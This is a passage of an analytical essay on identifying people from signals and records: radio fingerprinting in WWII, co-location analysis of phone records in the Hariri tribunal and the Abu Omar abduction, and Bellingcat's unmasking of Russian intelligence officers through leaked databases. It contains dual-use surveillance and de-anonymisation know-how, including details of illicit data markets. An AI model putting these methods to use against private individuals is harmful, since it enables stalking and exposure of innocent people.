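In radio fingerprinting, operators displayed the signal on a cathode-ray tube and photographed it on moving film. A poorly smoothed power supply left a ripple on the signal, and the relay that switched the transmitter on and off could affect the shape of each dot and dash. A station in New Zealand used such photographs to identify Japanese ships even when the ships changed their call signs every day.

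A transmitter's fingerprint is useful only if it stays the same and differs from those of other transmitters. According to Proc, German naval transmitters were too much alike, while Italian ships' transmitters were so erratic that they never looked the same twice. Italian shore stations were easier to identify because many had an unusual ripple frequency. TINA was also difficult to use on U-boats, because their operators had learned to send in such a standardised way that they were hard to tell apart.

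Neither Proc nor the Navy history gives an error rate for either method. Proc describes British and American results as poor, although British fingerprinting could tell a U-boat from a surface ship. The Navy history reports that the Americans used both methods extensively, along with direction finding, in "attempting to identify" individual boats. They evidently considered the methods worth the effort, but this doesn't show that the identifications were usually right.

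Even if TINA wrongly matched only 1% of operators, a search through 200 records would produce about two false matches. A separate test of the transmitter with a 5% false-match rate would rule out both about nine times out of ten, if the two tests' errors were independent.

### Why didn't SOE recognise the impostors?

The Allies also recorded their own agents. According to Proc, each agent sent the whole alphabet and the ten digits before leaving, so that analysts could compare his later messages with the recording. In principle, these comparisons should have exposed the Germans who were using captured SOE sets in the Netherlands to transmit to London.

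Proc doesn't say when the recordings began, so some of the captured operators may have left Britain before they did. The Germans also imitated the operators' styles. A slightly wrong fist was weak evidence that an agent was a prisoner, because his sending could also change when he was cold, frightened or using an unfamiliar key, and London heard him through static. The test was useless if a captured operator agreed to send the messages himself, since the fist would be genuine.

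Someone also had to measure the dots and dashes to make the comparison. This took time, and an operator at the home station was already busy trying to take down a weak signal correctly.

SOE might have done better by comparing the Dutch transmitters with one another. Half a dozen Germans were running fourteen of them, so at least one man must have been sending for three or more supposed agents. If his imitations were imperfect, the same habits might have shown up on several sets.

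### Missed stations and false traffic

Sorting stations by procedure failed when an agent's transmissions did not sound like an agent's. German listeners ignored a resistance transmitter in Oslo for about a year for this reason. R.S.S. called this a "loophole" in the German search. The Germans could not count the stations they missed through it.

The Funkabwehr grouped agents' links mainly by geography, while R.S.S. grouped them by procedure. It therefore put SOE's stations in the same group as SIS's, although the two services used different procedures. This probably made it harder for the Funkabwehr to tell which service a new station belonged to.

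In the summer of 1939 the Polish army tried to hide its organisation by giving each station three call signs and three frequencies. The Germans heard far more traffic than the Polish units they knew of could account for. Praun admits that the Germans could not work out a detailed tactical picture, but they did confirm that the Poles were assembling where the German General Staff expected. The extra call signs concealed which units were there, but the Poles would have needed radio silence to hide the presence of troops.

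According to the US Departments of the Army and the Air Force, an army can also send dummy messages, either to keep the volume steady on every link so that preparations for an attack cause no visible rise, or to create a rise where nothing is happening. If operators know the messages are meaningless, they may reveal the deception by acknowledging them very quickly and seldom asking for corrections, so in a well-run deception they don't know.

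Recognising an operator's fist could mislead listeners. Proc repeats a claim about Pearl Harbor by Eric Nave, an Australian naval officer whose operators monitored the Japanese. Before the attack, the Japanese navy reportedly moved radio operators from its aircraft carriers to other ships in home waters. Allied listeners recognised the operators' fists, wrongly assumed the men were still aboard the carriers, and concluded that the carriers were still in Japan.

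Proc also quotes a story that the British set up a phantom network of agents' radios in Britain and let the Germans locate and dismiss it. SOE then supposedly parachuted the same sets into occupied Europe, where the Germans would recognise their sound and ignore them. The first part is plausible, because the Germans usually stopped following a link once they knew both ends were outside their territory, unless they could read its messages. The second part is more doubtful, since new bearings would have shown that the sets had moved.

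Automatic sending removes an operator's fist from the signal. In August 1944 the Germans began testing KURIER, a device that sent about ten letters in about a fifth of a second, or roughly 600 words a minute. According to the US Navy history, the Allies never took a bearing on a KURIER signal, but the Germans did not get beyond experiments.

### Recognising transmitters by machine learning

Modern digital radios don't transmit an operator's distinctive Morse keying style, or "fist", but their signals still differ slightly because no two sets of components are identical. *A Generic Machine Learning Framework for Radio Frequency Fingerprinting* (Hiles and Ahmad, 2025) discusses how software can learn these differences. The hardest task is to identify the individual device and not just its type. Intelligence services can use these differences to recognise a transmitter they have heard before,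 and a wireless network can use them to check that a device is not an impostor.

In the simplest approach, engineers give the program many recordings labelled by transmitter, and it finds features that distinguish the devices. But the receiver and echoes from nearby buildings also affect each recording. If every recording of one transmitter comes from the same room, the program may learn that room's echoes instead of the transmitter's own defects, and can then fail when someone moves the transmitter. Temperature and ageing parts can also change the signal.

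A test with recordings from the same day, place and receiver as the training data is therefore likely to overstate a program's accuracy. A fairer test changes all three. Even a program that passes this test can identify only transmitters it already has on file. It can match two messages from the same unknown transmitter, but if an agent uses a new set once and throws it away, there is no second message to compare.

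## How did phone records expose the Hariri cell and the Abu Omar team?

A phone bought for a single operation, like a radio set used once and thrown away, gives analysts little to compare it with, but its user often carries another phone. Phone companies keep records of both, and after a few weeks an investigator may notice that the two phones are repeatedly in the same places.

Investigators in Beirut and Milan used phone records to find the people behind an assassination and an abduction. They knew when and where each crime had happened, which made the search much easier than one with no known event to start from. They began with the phones that had been active near the scene and looked among them for a closed calling group, a set of phones whose users call one another and hardly anyone else. To identify the users, they then needed another record, such as a hotel booking or the call records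 of an ordinary phone, that matched the group's movements and had a name attached.

A closed group is a sensible precaution, because a conspirator who never rings his family on his secret phone creates no call records linking it to them. But it also makes the phones conspicuous. Most people who make forty calls in a month will ring people who have no reason to ring each other, such as a relative, a colleague and perhaps a garage. If all forty calls go to the same five numbers, and those numbers also call only within the group, an investigator can easily pick out the caller once he is looking at the right few thousand phones.

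### Two phones in one pocket

Two phones are co-located when they are repeatedly in the same places at the same times, which suggests that one person or group carries both. A single match is stronger evidence when few other phones were there.

Suppose an investigator is trying to identify who carries a secret phone and has the records of 500,000 ordinary phones, one of which belongs to the same person. The secret phone appears in three places during a week. The investigator expects the owner's ordinary phone to appear nearby in the same hour 80% of the time, since the owner will sometimes leave it at home or not use it. The weight of a match is this 80% divided by the share of unrelated phones that would also appear nearby in that hour.

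| Sighting of the secret phone | Unrelated phones at that cell in that hour | Weight of a match |
|---|---|---|
| City centre, Monday noon | 2%, or 10,000 phones | 40 |
| Village, Wednesday evening | 0.02%, or 100 phones | 4,000 |
| Airport suburb, Friday morning | 2%, or 10,000 phones | 40 |

The match in the village counts for a hundred times as much as the one in the city centre. If the sightings are independent, the investigator can multiply their weights, so an ordinary phone that matches on Monday and Wednesday has a combined weight of 160,000. The chance that it is the right phone is still only about 24%, because he searched half a million phones and about two unrelated ones would match on both days by luck. If it also matches on Friday, the chance rises to about 93%.

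Repeated sightings in one place narrow the search much less, because many of the same phones return. If 60% of Monday's 10,000 city-centre phones are back at noon on Tuesday, a second match there leaves 6,000 candidates instead of 200. One trip to an unusual place can therefore narrow the search more than weeks of matches close to home.

The records can also rule a phone out. If the secret phone makes a call and the ordinary phone makes one 30 km away five minutes later, a single owner would have had to travel at 360 km/h.

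The same arithmetic makes most people's movements distinctive. *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), a study of mobile-phone records, found that a handful of places and times was enough to single out most of the people in a very large data set. The searcher must already know that the person was in those places at those times, however, and a match does not by itself produce a name. Even so, someone who changes his SIM card and handset but keeps the same home, job and weekend trips can still be recognized by his movements.

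### Captain Eid's search

On 14 February 2005 a bomb equivalent to about 2,500 kg of TNT exploded near the St Georges Hotel in Beirut. It killed Rafik Hariri, a former prime minister of Lebanon, and 21 other people. Shortly afterwards, callers directed Al-Jazeera and Reuters to a video in a tree. In the video, Ahmad Abu Adass, a young man who had disappeared from his home a month earlier, claimed the attack for an Islamist group. The group did not exist, and Abu Adass was not the bomber.

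Captain Wissam Eid, a technical expert in the Lebanese police, asked for the phone records, and a judge ordered the country's two mobile companies to produce their records of calls and text messages for the four months before the bombing. According to a press account quoted by the security writer Schneier, Eid studied them in secret for months. He looked at the calls of Hariri and his entourage, the places Abu Adass had been before he vanished, and every call along the route that Hariri's convoy took on the day of the bombing.

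According to NOW Lebanon (2010), Eid then eliminated numbers that belonged to victims or to people with solid alibis, which left a few phones that called only each other. He linked these to other groups of phones by co-location and filed a report in 2006.

United Nations investigators apparently forgot about Eid's report. In late 2007 they obtained the records of all calls made in Lebanon during 2005 and hired a British firm to analyse them. The investigators rediscovered Eid's work only after the firm had found a network of eight phones that shadowed Hariri in the weeks before his death. If the two searches really were independent, their agreement is good evidence that the network was not an artefact of Eid's method. A car bomb killed Eid in January 2008.

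Prosecutors at the Special Tribunal for Lebanon, an international court set up to try the case, labelled the groups of phones by colour. They alleged that the assassination team used the Red phones and that people with Blue and Yellow phones had watched Hariri beforehand. The961, a Lebanese news site, counts thirteen Yellow phones, four of them held by people who also carried Red ones. The alleged commanders had three Green phones. The users of the Purple phones allegedly arranged the false claim of responsibility.

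The Purple users were much less careful than the others. The Daily Star (2017) reports that the court reclassified their phones as a "group" instead of a closed network, because the users had used them before the conspiracy and for personal calls. A judge asked why two of the accused would have called each other on such phones. The witness, Platt, replied that he did not think they had expected the investigation to go that far. On this view, they treated only the phones closest to the killing as dangerous. But an investigator who finds those phones will next look at whoever was in contact with their users.

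### Who used Green 071?

The records can show that a phone belonged to a network without showing who used it. The tribunal's judges disagreed most clearly about this over one Green phone, which the prosecution called Green 071. Someone had subscribed to it in July 2004 with a false identity document, so the subscriber's name didn't identify the user. The prosecution alleged that Hassan Habib Merhi had used it from 24 September 2004 to 7 February 2005.

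The user of Green 071 made and received only 43 calls in that time, about one every three days. All but two were with Green 023, which the court attributed to Mustafa Badreddine, the alleged head of the conspiracy. Merhi had two other phones, Purple 231 and one known as the Grey mobile. According to the Special Tribunal for Lebanon's *Appeal Judgment* (2022), a witness named Philips looked for calls on Green 071 that were close enough in time to calls on either of these phones to compare.

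Philips found 40 such pairs. In 21 of them the phones had used the same cell, or overlapping cells if they were on different networks, so he classified them as "could be co-located". In the other 19 the cells were some distance apart, but one person would have had time to travel between them, so he said that these "would not preclude co-location". He found no pair of calls that one person could not have made.

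The 19 pairs are weak evidence because they only fail to rule Merhi out. Even the 21 closer matches prove little individually, because all three phones were mostly in the crowded southern suburbs of Beirut. Two neighbours with similar working hours might produce many of the same records.

Trips away from the suburbs were more revealing. The trial judges identified three occasions when Green 071 and one of Merhi's phones had been together outside them, once near the airport, once in central Beirut and once about 50 km south of the city. On the southern trip the phones used a cell that covered Ain Qana, where Merhi owned land. Few unrelated phones from the suburbs would have been there, as with the village in the invented example.

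The phones also had a similar daily pattern. Another witness, Andrew Donaldson, pointed out that Green 071 and Purple 231 most often used the same two cells, one mainly by day and the other mainly at night. He concluded that one man worked near the first and lived near the second. The trial judges did not see this pattern for Green 071. They counted 18:00 to 6:00 as night and found that 11 of the phone's 20 connections through the supposed workplace cell were at night. They had miscounted, and the correct number was six. The night-time share was therefore 30% rather than 55%, which fits Donaldson's explanation much better.

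In 2020 the trial judges held that there were too few calls and too little movement to attribute the phone Green 071 to Merhi beyond reasonable doubt. In 2022 the appeal judges agreed that the sample was limited, but held that the trial judges had given too little weight to its quality. They concluded that Merhi's use of the phone was the only reasonable explanation for all the evidence taken together.

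Merhi's lawyers argued that the counting error was minor and that the calls were too few. They also objected to the prosecution's use of his contacts with other suspects, since a call can have many explanations when nobody knows what was said. The appeal judges accepted some of this and held that his contacts showed at most that he might have known the user of Green 071.

The judges were just as cautious about the prosecution's claim that the phone had changed hands in September 2004. Its user had exchanged 190 calls with four other phones in less than a month, then almost stopped calling anyone except Badreddine. The phone also began to use different network cells. A new owner would explain both changes, but the judges thought the old owner might equally have moved house or had a new reason to call.

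Co-location evidence also cannot easily distinguish one man with two phones from two men who travel together. A driver, bodyguard or brother could have gone with Merhi to Ain Qana. The best counterargument is that the phones never clearly separated in over four months, although with only 43 calls there were few chances to catch them apart. The appeal judges were probably right that Merhi used Green 071, but the trial judges' hesitation is understandable.

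### How precisely can a cell place a phone?

A call record gives the cell that handled a call, not the caller's position. The experts estimated the position using "best server" maps, which predict which cell will have the strongest signal at each point. The maps are estimates, and a phone does not always use the expected cell.

This mattered most for the afternoon of the attack, when, according to the prosecution, two Purple users were close to where the calls to the news organisations were made and the video was left. The trial judges relied on an estimate that the maps were 60 to 70% accurate, and allowed for a wider area in which the two could have been. They also worried about congestion on the mobile network after the explosion. When a cell is full, the network can pass a call to a neighbouring cell (directed retry), so that the call record points to the wrong part of the city.

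Both doubts are reasonable in principle. If the possible area triples and contains three times as many phones, a match is only a third as strong. The village match in the example would fall from 4,000 to about 1,300, which is still strong, but in a crowded district the same reduction could be decisive. The appeal judges held that the trial judges had taken these doubts too far, because they had drawn the possible areas too wide and because congestion had not made the records unreliable for placing the phones in a general area.

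A court also has to trust the records themselves. The Leiden Guidelines' *Call data records*, a guide to this kind of evidence in international courts, says that raw call records are of no practical use to judges. Whoever presents them must explain how the phone company created, stored and retrieved them, and call a witness to describe how analysts turned them into readable tables. A copying mistake at that stage would affect every later conclusion.

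### Why the judges convicted some of the accused and not others

The presiding trial judge, quoted by Courthouse News, said there was no case against the accused without telecommunications evidence. The prosecution had mapped the movements of more than fifty phones. The judges tried all of the accused in their absence.

In August 2020 the trial judges convicted only Salim Jamil Ayyash. They attributed two phones to him, a Green one and a Red one known as Red 741. According to the International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Salim Jamil Ayyash, Hassan Habib Merhi, Hussein Hassan Oneissi*, the judges held that without Red 741 there would have been no evidence linking him to the attack. The users of the Red phones had followed Hariri and prepared for his convoy to pass, so once the judges were satisfied that Ayyash had carried one, it was hard to explain innocently.

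The case against Hussein Hassan Oneissi and Assad Hassan Sabra was different, because using a Purple phone did not in itself implicate someone in the murder. The trial judges held that using the phones, calling each other and being somewhere near the places where the false claim was made did not prove that the two men knew about the attack and accepted it. The judges acquitted Merhi for lack of evidence about what he had done. Badreddine's death in Syria in 2016 had ended the proceedings against him.

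The prosecution appealed against the acquittals of Merhi and Oneissi, and in March 2022 the appeal judges convicted both. They disagreed with the trial judges about the phone evidence, pointing out that the Purple users had all discarded their phones after the attack. They found that Merhi had coordinated the false claim through Oneissi and the user of a third Purple phone.

The appeal judges also changed the legal test, so the reversal rested on a new standard as well as a new reading of the phone records. The trial judges had required proof that the accomplices knew Hariri was the target, but the appeal judges held that knowing someone would set off a large bomb in a public place was enough. They later sentenced both men to life imprisonment, but according to UN News' *Justice served* (2023), the two men and Ayyash were still at large when the tribunal closed.

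### The Abu Omar team

On 17 February 2003, two years before Hariri's death, a CIA team in Milan seized Hassan Mustafa Osama Nasr, an Egyptian imam better known as Abu Omar. The Americans sent him to Egypt, where his jailers tortured him.

The Milan police, like Eid, began with the phones active around the scene. They found a group whose users had been in frequent contact with one another, and traced the phones' movements before and after the abduction. The team had been living in hotels. A cell record cannot show which room a phone was in, or which of several neighbouring hotels, but a guest register can narrow this down. If a phone spent three nights near one hotel and the next four near another, the police could look for a guest who had checked out of the first and into the second on the day the phone moved.

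Hotel guests show a passport and usually pay by card, so a match in the registers led to further records of payments, hired cars and flights. The secret phones were in the same places as the suspects' hotel bookings, so the police could identify the suspects even if they carried no ordinary phones.

A hotel register shows only the name the guest gave, and an intelligence officer may travel on documents in a false name. A false name can be enough to reconstruct what he did, because it connects his room, car and flight. It is much less useful for arresting him after he has gone home.

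The investigation still went further than most. Italy opened criminal proceedings against twenty-six CIA members and some of its own secret service agents, according to the legal article *Extraordinary Renditions nella giurisprudenza della Corte europea dei diritti umani*. But the Italian government invoked state secrecy, which obstructed the case. In 2016 the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously in Nasr and Ghali v. Italy that Italy had violated Abu Omar's rights, including the prohibition of torture and the right to liberty, according to the court's *The CIA's abduction and extrajudicial transfer to Egypt* (2016). The judgment was about Italy's responsibility, so it can't be used to assess how reliable the phone analysis was.

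In both cities, investigators were much better at linking phones than at proving who held them. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the Hariri prosecutors never identified the other five members of the Red network, although they could follow the phones through the weeks of surveillance. The appeal judges who convicted Merhi and Oneissi found that a third person had helped them with the false claim, but referred to that person only as "the user of Purple 018".

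## How did leaked phone and travel records unmask Russian intelligence officers?

In Russia, anyone with a few hundred euros could buy phone records like those Captain Eid needed a judge's order to get in Lebanon. The sellers were people who had access to the records. Russians call this practice *probiv*, which Bellingcat's *Boris Nemtsov Tailed by FSB Squad Prior to 2015 Murder* (2022) translates roughly as "lookup". The report says employers and the Russian authorities use it as well as journalists. Bellingcat is a group of investigators who work with public and leaked data. With partners such as The Insider, a Russian news site, it used probiv to identify officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, and the FSB, its domestic security service.

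### What the market sells

Much of the data comes from low-level employees of banks, phone companies and police departments. According to Bellingcat's *Hunting the Hunters* (2020), these employees look up telephone records with locations, passenger lists and home addresses, and sell them directly or through dealers. Buyers can also get data from bots on the messaging app Telegram, without going through an employee. For about 10 euros, one bot could supply a GRU officer's birth date, passport number, licence plate, court records and usual parking places in two or three minutes.

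A dealer could invent a record, or an intelligence service could plant one. Andrey Zakharov, a BBC journalist, tested the market by buying his own passport file for about 2,000 roubles (22 euros) and his own and a relative's phone records for less than 10,000 roubles. The data were accurate, but he tried only a couple of sellers.

Bellingcat checks new records against older leaks, because the authorities can change their own databases but not the copies that other people downloaded years ago. For example, an officer's birth date in a newly bought file should match the one in a vehicle database that leaked in 2013. This check works well against recent forgeries, but less well against a false identity that the state entered in its registers before the leaks, because the old copies will contain it too.

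### From "Petrov" to Mishkin

In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used the nerve agent Novichok to poison Sergei Skripal, a former GRU officer convicted of spying for Britain, and his daughter Yulia. The Skripals survived, but Dawn Sturgess died in July after coming across the discarded poison. The British authorities accused two men who had travelled under the names Alexander Petrov and Ruslan Boshirov. The men told the Russian broadcaster RT that they were tourists who had long planned to visit Salisbury.

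The airline's passenger list showed that the men had booked the evening before they flew. Bellingcat's *Skripal Poisoning Suspect's Passport Data Shows Link to Security Services* (2018) gives the time as 20:00 GMT, or 22:00 in Moscow. One of these must be wrong, since Moscow is three hours ahead of GMT, but either time contradicts the men's story. Petrov's passport file contained no documents or addresses from before 2009, although he was supposedly born in 1979. It was also stamped "Do not provide any information".

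The stamp included a telephone number, which a 2012 directory assigned to a defence ministry exchange. According to Bellingcat's *Skripal Suspects Confirmed as GRU Operatives* (2018), Petrov's travel passport number was also only 26 lower than that of Eduard Shishmakov, a GRU officer who had travelled under a false surname. This suggested that one office had issued both passports to the same service.

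None of this revealed Petrov's real name. Shishmakov had kept his first name and birth date, so the investigators guessed that Petrov might have done the same. According to Bellingcat's *Full report* (2018), they searched leaked St Petersburg databases for an Alexander Yevgenyevich born on 13 July 1979. (Yevgenyevich is a patronymic, a middle name taken from the father's first name.) They chose the city because Petrov's file listed an earlier passport from there. They found one match, Alexander Mishkin.

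At this stage Mishkin was only a lead. About 3,000 boys were born in Russia each day in 1979. If one in ten was named Alexander and one in thirty had a father named Yevgeny, about ten boys born that day would match both. St Petersburg has roughly 3% of Russia's population, so the chance of finding at least one unrelated match there would be about one in four.

Car records made the case much stronger. The investigators found a man with Mishkin's full name in a Moscow telephone database, and his number led them to a Volvo in a 2013 insurance database. The car had come from St Petersburg, and a 2014 database listed its owner's address as Khoroshevskoye Shosse 76B, the headquarters of the GRU.

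Bellingcat then obtained a scan of Mishkin's 2001 passport, and a face recognition specialist matched its photograph to Petrov's. A reporter from The Insider went to Loyga, Mishkin's home village, where residents recognised Petrov as "our local boy". Their testimony is especially valuable because it did not come from a Russian database.

This method would not have worked for Boshirov, because his cover changed his birth date and birthplace as well as his name. According to Meduza's *GRU colonel, Hero of Russia, Chechen War vet* (2018), the investigators asked which military schools would have trained such an officer and found a similar face in an academy's yearbook photograph. Text near the photograph about graduates with the Hero of Russia award led them to Colonel Anatoliy Chepiga, and they used his passport file to test the match.

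A third suspect had travelled as Sergey Fedotov. The investigators searched a 2012 Moscow database and found fifteen men with Fedotov's patronymic and birth date. One of them, Denis Sergeev, lived in the dormitory of a GRU academy. Bellingcat's *The Search for Denis Sergeev* (2019) reports that face-recognition software gave a score of 78.2% when comparing Fedotov's passport photograph with a still from a 1999 documentary. That score is not the probability that the pictures show the same man. Sergeev's address and his bookings with GRU colleagues are easier to assess.

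### The team that followed Navalny

On 20 August 2020 the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny collapsed on a flight from Tomsk, in Siberia, to Moscow. A German military laboratory, two other European laboratories and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons identified a nerve agent of the Novichok group.

Bellingcat already suspected SC Signal, a Moscow institute, of developing nerve agents for the GRU, so it looked for calls between the institute's executives and the GRU before the poisoning. It found only one. It did find a surge of calls with the FSB, and on 6 July four FSB employees called the institute's director. The records contradicted the investigators' first guess that the GRU was involved.

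They next searched passenger lists. They assumed that anyone following Navalny would avoid his flights, so they looked for people who had flown to Novosibirsk on the day he arrived or the day before, and had tickets from Tomsk to Moscow on 20 or 21 August. They found a passenger named Aleksey Frolov, who shared a return booking with Ivan Spiridonov and Vladimir Panyaev. Frolov and Spiridonov had no tax numbers, cars or registered homes, but Panyaev was using his real name. On GetContact, an app that pools its users' contact lists, someone had saved his number under "FSB Vladimir Alexandrovich Panyaev".

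Anyone who searches thousands of passengers for an unusual itinerary may find an innocent person who fits. Panyaev's earlier trips were a better test, because the investigators had not used them to select him. He and Frolov had been to Kaliningrad and Chelyabinsk when Navalny was there. Bellingcat's *FSB Team of Chemical Weapon Experts Implicated in Alexey Navalny Novichok Poisoning* (2020) counted 37 trips by the team to Navalny's destinations between 2017 and 2020.

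Only one of the team's known group trips in 2017 did not overlap with Navalny's. That trip was to Astrakhan, and Navalny had a ticket there too, but he cancelled after an attacker threw antiseptic in his face. The near absence of other trips is more revealing than the number of matches, because a large team that travels constantly might by chance match many trips by a politician who also travels constantly.

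Coincidences do happen, though. Panyaev lived in the same apartment building as Navalny, and Bellingcat thinks this was probably chance.

Frolov was a cover identity for Alexei Alexandrov, an FSB officer and doctor. Alexandrov was born on 16 June 1981, exactly a year after Frolov's supposed birthday, and his wife's maiden name was Frolova. He used a temporary phone in Siberia but briefly switched on his own phone twice. On 14 August, his own phone connected near the Novosibirsk hotels used by Navalny and a colleague. At 00:48 on 20 August, it exchanged one byte of data in Tomsk, a short drive from Navalny's hotel.

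The temporary phones hid most of the team's movements, but its colleagues in Moscow kept using ordinary ones. Bellingcat could therefore see that Colonel Stanislav Makshakov, the team's supervisor, exchanged messages through the night of 19–20 August. It had linked the number to Makshakov because someone had used it to pay for parking a car registered in his name.

| Conclusion | Records | Inference |
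|---|---|---|
| Petrov was Mishkin | Shared first name, patronymic and birth date; Mishkin's car at the GRU's address | One man used both identities, as photographs and villagers also suggested |
| Frolov was Alexandrov | Frolov's tickets; Alexandrov's phone in the same cities | One man used both identities |
| The team followed Navalny | Matching trips over several years | The trips had a common purpose |
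| The team poisoned Navalny | Officers near his hotel; calls to chemical weapons experts | The calls concerned the poison, and someone in the team used it |

The last conclusion requires the most inference, because no record showed what the callers said or who handled the poison. Bellingcat says the calls of 6 July cannot on their own be conclusively linked to Navalny. It also argues that officers trained in medicine and chemical weapons were an odd choice for ordinary surveillance, which is a strong but circumstantial point.

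The best additional evidence came from the content of a phone call. Navalny, posing as a senior official's aide, called Konstantin Kudryavtsev, a member of the team, who talked about cleaning Navalny's clothes. Travel records had already shown that Kudryavtsev spent less than ten hours on 25 August in Omsk, where the clothes had been. The FSB called the recording a fake.

### Denials and official findings

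President Putin said that Petrov and Boshirov were civilians and denied that the state had tried to kill Navalny. The Nation (Thailand)'s *Bellingcat breaks stories that newsrooms envy* quotes him as joking that if state agents had wanted to, "they would have probably finished the job". Russia maintained that Navalny had no trace of a nerve agent in his body while he was in the country.

In December 2018 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Chepiga and Mishkin as GRU operatives. Its *Notice of OFAC Sanctions Actions* (Federal Register, 2018) lists Boshirov and Petrov as their aliases. But the notice appeared after Bellingcat's reports and gives no evidence for the identifications, so it may not be independent confirmation. According to The New Times, a Russian magazine, the British security services later also identified Chepiga, Mishkin and Sergeev.

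The Dawn Sturgess Inquiry, a British public inquiry that reported in December 2025, was sure that Russia had produced the Novichok. According to the German broadcaster DW, the inquiry's chairman, Lord Hughes, held Petrov, Boshirov, their GRU superiors and Putin morally responsible for Sturgess's death. Temple Garden Chambers' *Dawn Sturgess Inquiry report published* (2025) says British prosecutors have charged three suspected GRU officers, but Russia refuses to extradite them. As a result, no criminal court has tested the evidence against them.

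In August 2021, Britain and the United States imposed sanctions on several FSB officers, including Alexandrov and Panyaev, over the Navalny poisoning. The sanctions did not involve a trial either.

### Patterns that one officer cannot remove

Alexandrov could have avoided his two mistakes by leaving his own phone in Moscow, but he had no control over his supervisor's phone or the rule by which the FSB chose his false name. Bellingcat found that the FSB usually kept an officer's first name and his day and month of birth, changed the year by one, and often took the surname from his wife or girlfriend. This helps the officer remember his cover, but it also lets investigators search for it. If one man in ten has a particular first name, only about one unrelated man in 3,650 will share both that name and the birthday. If the surname also matches one on the wife's side, coincidence is very unlikely.

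Issuing passports in batches creates a similar problem. Each passport may look ordinary, but once investigators identify one officer, they can check who holds the neighbouring numbers. The American sanctions notice lists consecutive passport numbers, 100135555 and 100135556, for two other GRU officers, Evgenii Serebriakov and Aleksei Morenets.

Morenets had also registered a car at the address of his unit. When investigators searched for that address, they found 305 people, with their passport numbers and, in most cases, mobile numbers. Bellingcat's *305 Car Registrations May Point to Massive GRU Security Breach* (2018) presents their membership of the unit only as a possibility. A similar search for an FSB special operations centre found 191 people besides Mikhail Shvets, another member of the Navalny team. None had given an apartment number, and 84% were men. A shared address is good evidence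 of a group, but it does not show what each person in the group does.

Addresses can leak from unexpected places, such as food delivery services. Bellingcat's *Food Delivery Leak Unmasks Russian Security Agents* (2022) describes a customer who had signed up with his work email address and had been on the phone to a member of the FSB team on the night of Navalny's poisoning.

Deleting records can help investigators find more people connected with an operation. After the first Skripal reports, the Russian authorities removed the suspects' real and false identities from state databases. Bellingcat noticed that searches on an official tax website no longer found the suspects, though they still found other known GRU officers. It then looked for more officers who had disappeared from the website and found one who had travelled to Bulgaria shortly before Sergeev.

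The FSB team's records were still available two years later. Christo Grozev, who led Bellingcat's research, told DW that the unit was so secret that its members could not easily ask other services to delete their data.

### The exposure is not only Russian

The US Justice Department's Inspector General described a similar danger to American officers in a June 2025 audit of the FBI's response to "ubiquitous technical surveillance". In 2018 a person connected to a Mexican drug cartel told the FBI that the cartel had hired a hacker to watch the US embassy in Mexico City. The hacker identified an FBI official and used his phone number to obtain his calls and locations. According to the FBI, the hacker also followed him through the city's cameras to see whom he met. The cartel then reportedly intimidated some potential informants and killed others. The story depends partly on an informant, but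 the Inspector General treated the threat as serious and called the FBI's response disjointed.

A foreign state can steal phone records in bulk instead of buying them one officer at a time. In November 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, said that hackers linked to China had broken into several telecommunications companies and stolen customers' call records. The campaign is known as Salt Typhoon, and China denied involvement. Someone with these records could start from a government office's known number and see who called it regularly, much as Bellingcat did with SC Signal.

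Phone apps collect location data for advertising, and brokers resell some of it with a device identifier in place of a name. In 2024 journalists at netzpolitik.org and Bavaria's public broadcaster received about 3.6 billion phone locations from a broker as a free sample. They could follow phones from military and intelligence sites in Germany to private homes, and a home address can often be used to find the phone owner's name.

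### Should journalists buy stolen records?

Many newsrooms refuse to buy such data. A journalist who pays a corrupt clerk supports a market that stalkers can also use, and the clerk may go to prison. A passenger list also exposes everyone on the plane. Readers usually cannot check the records, because publishing them in full would expose still more people.

Bellingcat defends its use of bought records mainly by saying that no police force was investigating Navalny's poisoning, and that Russia, the only country with jurisdiction, was accused of it. It also says that it checks bought records against other sources, and that the same corruption that threatens ordinary Russians can expose their security services. It tries to limit the danger to its sources as well. After reports that the FSB was hunting for leaks in the passport system, it decided not to ask anyone there for Mishkin's file.

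The reply is convincing for Navalny, where the alternative was probably no investigation, but less so for Skripal, because the British police were already working on the case. The police declined to comment on "speculation regarding" the suspects' identities, according to *UK: Bellingcat names second Skripal poisoning suspect as Russian GRU agent*, a news report archived by the UN refugee agency. Publishing the names still had some value, since it contradicted Putin's claim that the men were tourists. But it also warned the Russian authorities, who began deleting records that might have identified others.

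Russia prosecuted individual data sellers for years, and in late 2024 it created a separate crime of illegally collecting, storing or passing on personal data in digital form. The new law also covers people who run services that distribute such data, and the most serious cases carry up to ten years in prison. Since May 2025, companies that repeatedly leak data have faced fines based on their turnover. These measures may make clerks more cautious and new records more expensive, but investigators abroad still have the databases they have already copied.

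## Can software pick unknown couriers out of a country's phone records?

Captain Eid started with a bombing and Bellingcat with two poisonings. The American officers looking for Osama bin Laden started instead with a nickname, Abu Ahmed al-Kuwaiti, that belonged to a courier for al-Qaeda's leaders. A courier carries messages by hand so that the people he works for can stay off the phone and out of the phone records, but he still has to travel and usually has a phone of his own.

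### Bin Laden's courier

After American forces killed bin Laden in May 2011, officials told reporters that detainees had supplied the courier's nickname and described him as one of the few bin Laden trusted. The CIA had tortured some of its detainees, and the agency's defenders took the officials' account as vindication. The Senate Intelligence Committee disputed this in its December 2014 report on CIA detention. It said the CIA had a phone number and an email address linked to the courier in 2002, before any of the agency's own prisoners had talked about him, and that prisoners of other governments had also described him. The committee also said the most accurate account from a CIA prisoner came from Hassan Ghul in January 2004, before his interrogators used what the agency called "enhanced" techniques. The CIA replied that information other prisoners gave after such treatment had made the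 courier look more important, and that no one could know in hindsight whether they would have talked without it.

The two sides disagree about which prisoners mattered and why they talked. Neither claims that software picked the courier out of a mass of phone records.

Phone interception later helped find him. According to press accounts based on unnamed officials, in 2010 American listeners overheard him talking to an old friend whose calls they were already monitoring. Pakistanis working for the CIA then spotted his car around Peshawar, and agents followed him to a house in Abbottabad. The Intercept (2015) says briefly that the CIA tracked the courier through calling patterns. If the press accounts are right, the content of one call and the people who followed the car were at least as important as those patterns.

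The courier reportedly kept the battery out of his phone until he was about 90 minutes' drive from home. At 60 km/h that is 90 km, so an investigator who knew about the habit and located the phone exactly would still have had to search about 25,000 square kilometres for the house. The precaution kept the house's location out of the phone company's records, but it did not protect him from someone following his car.

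### When silence is suspicious

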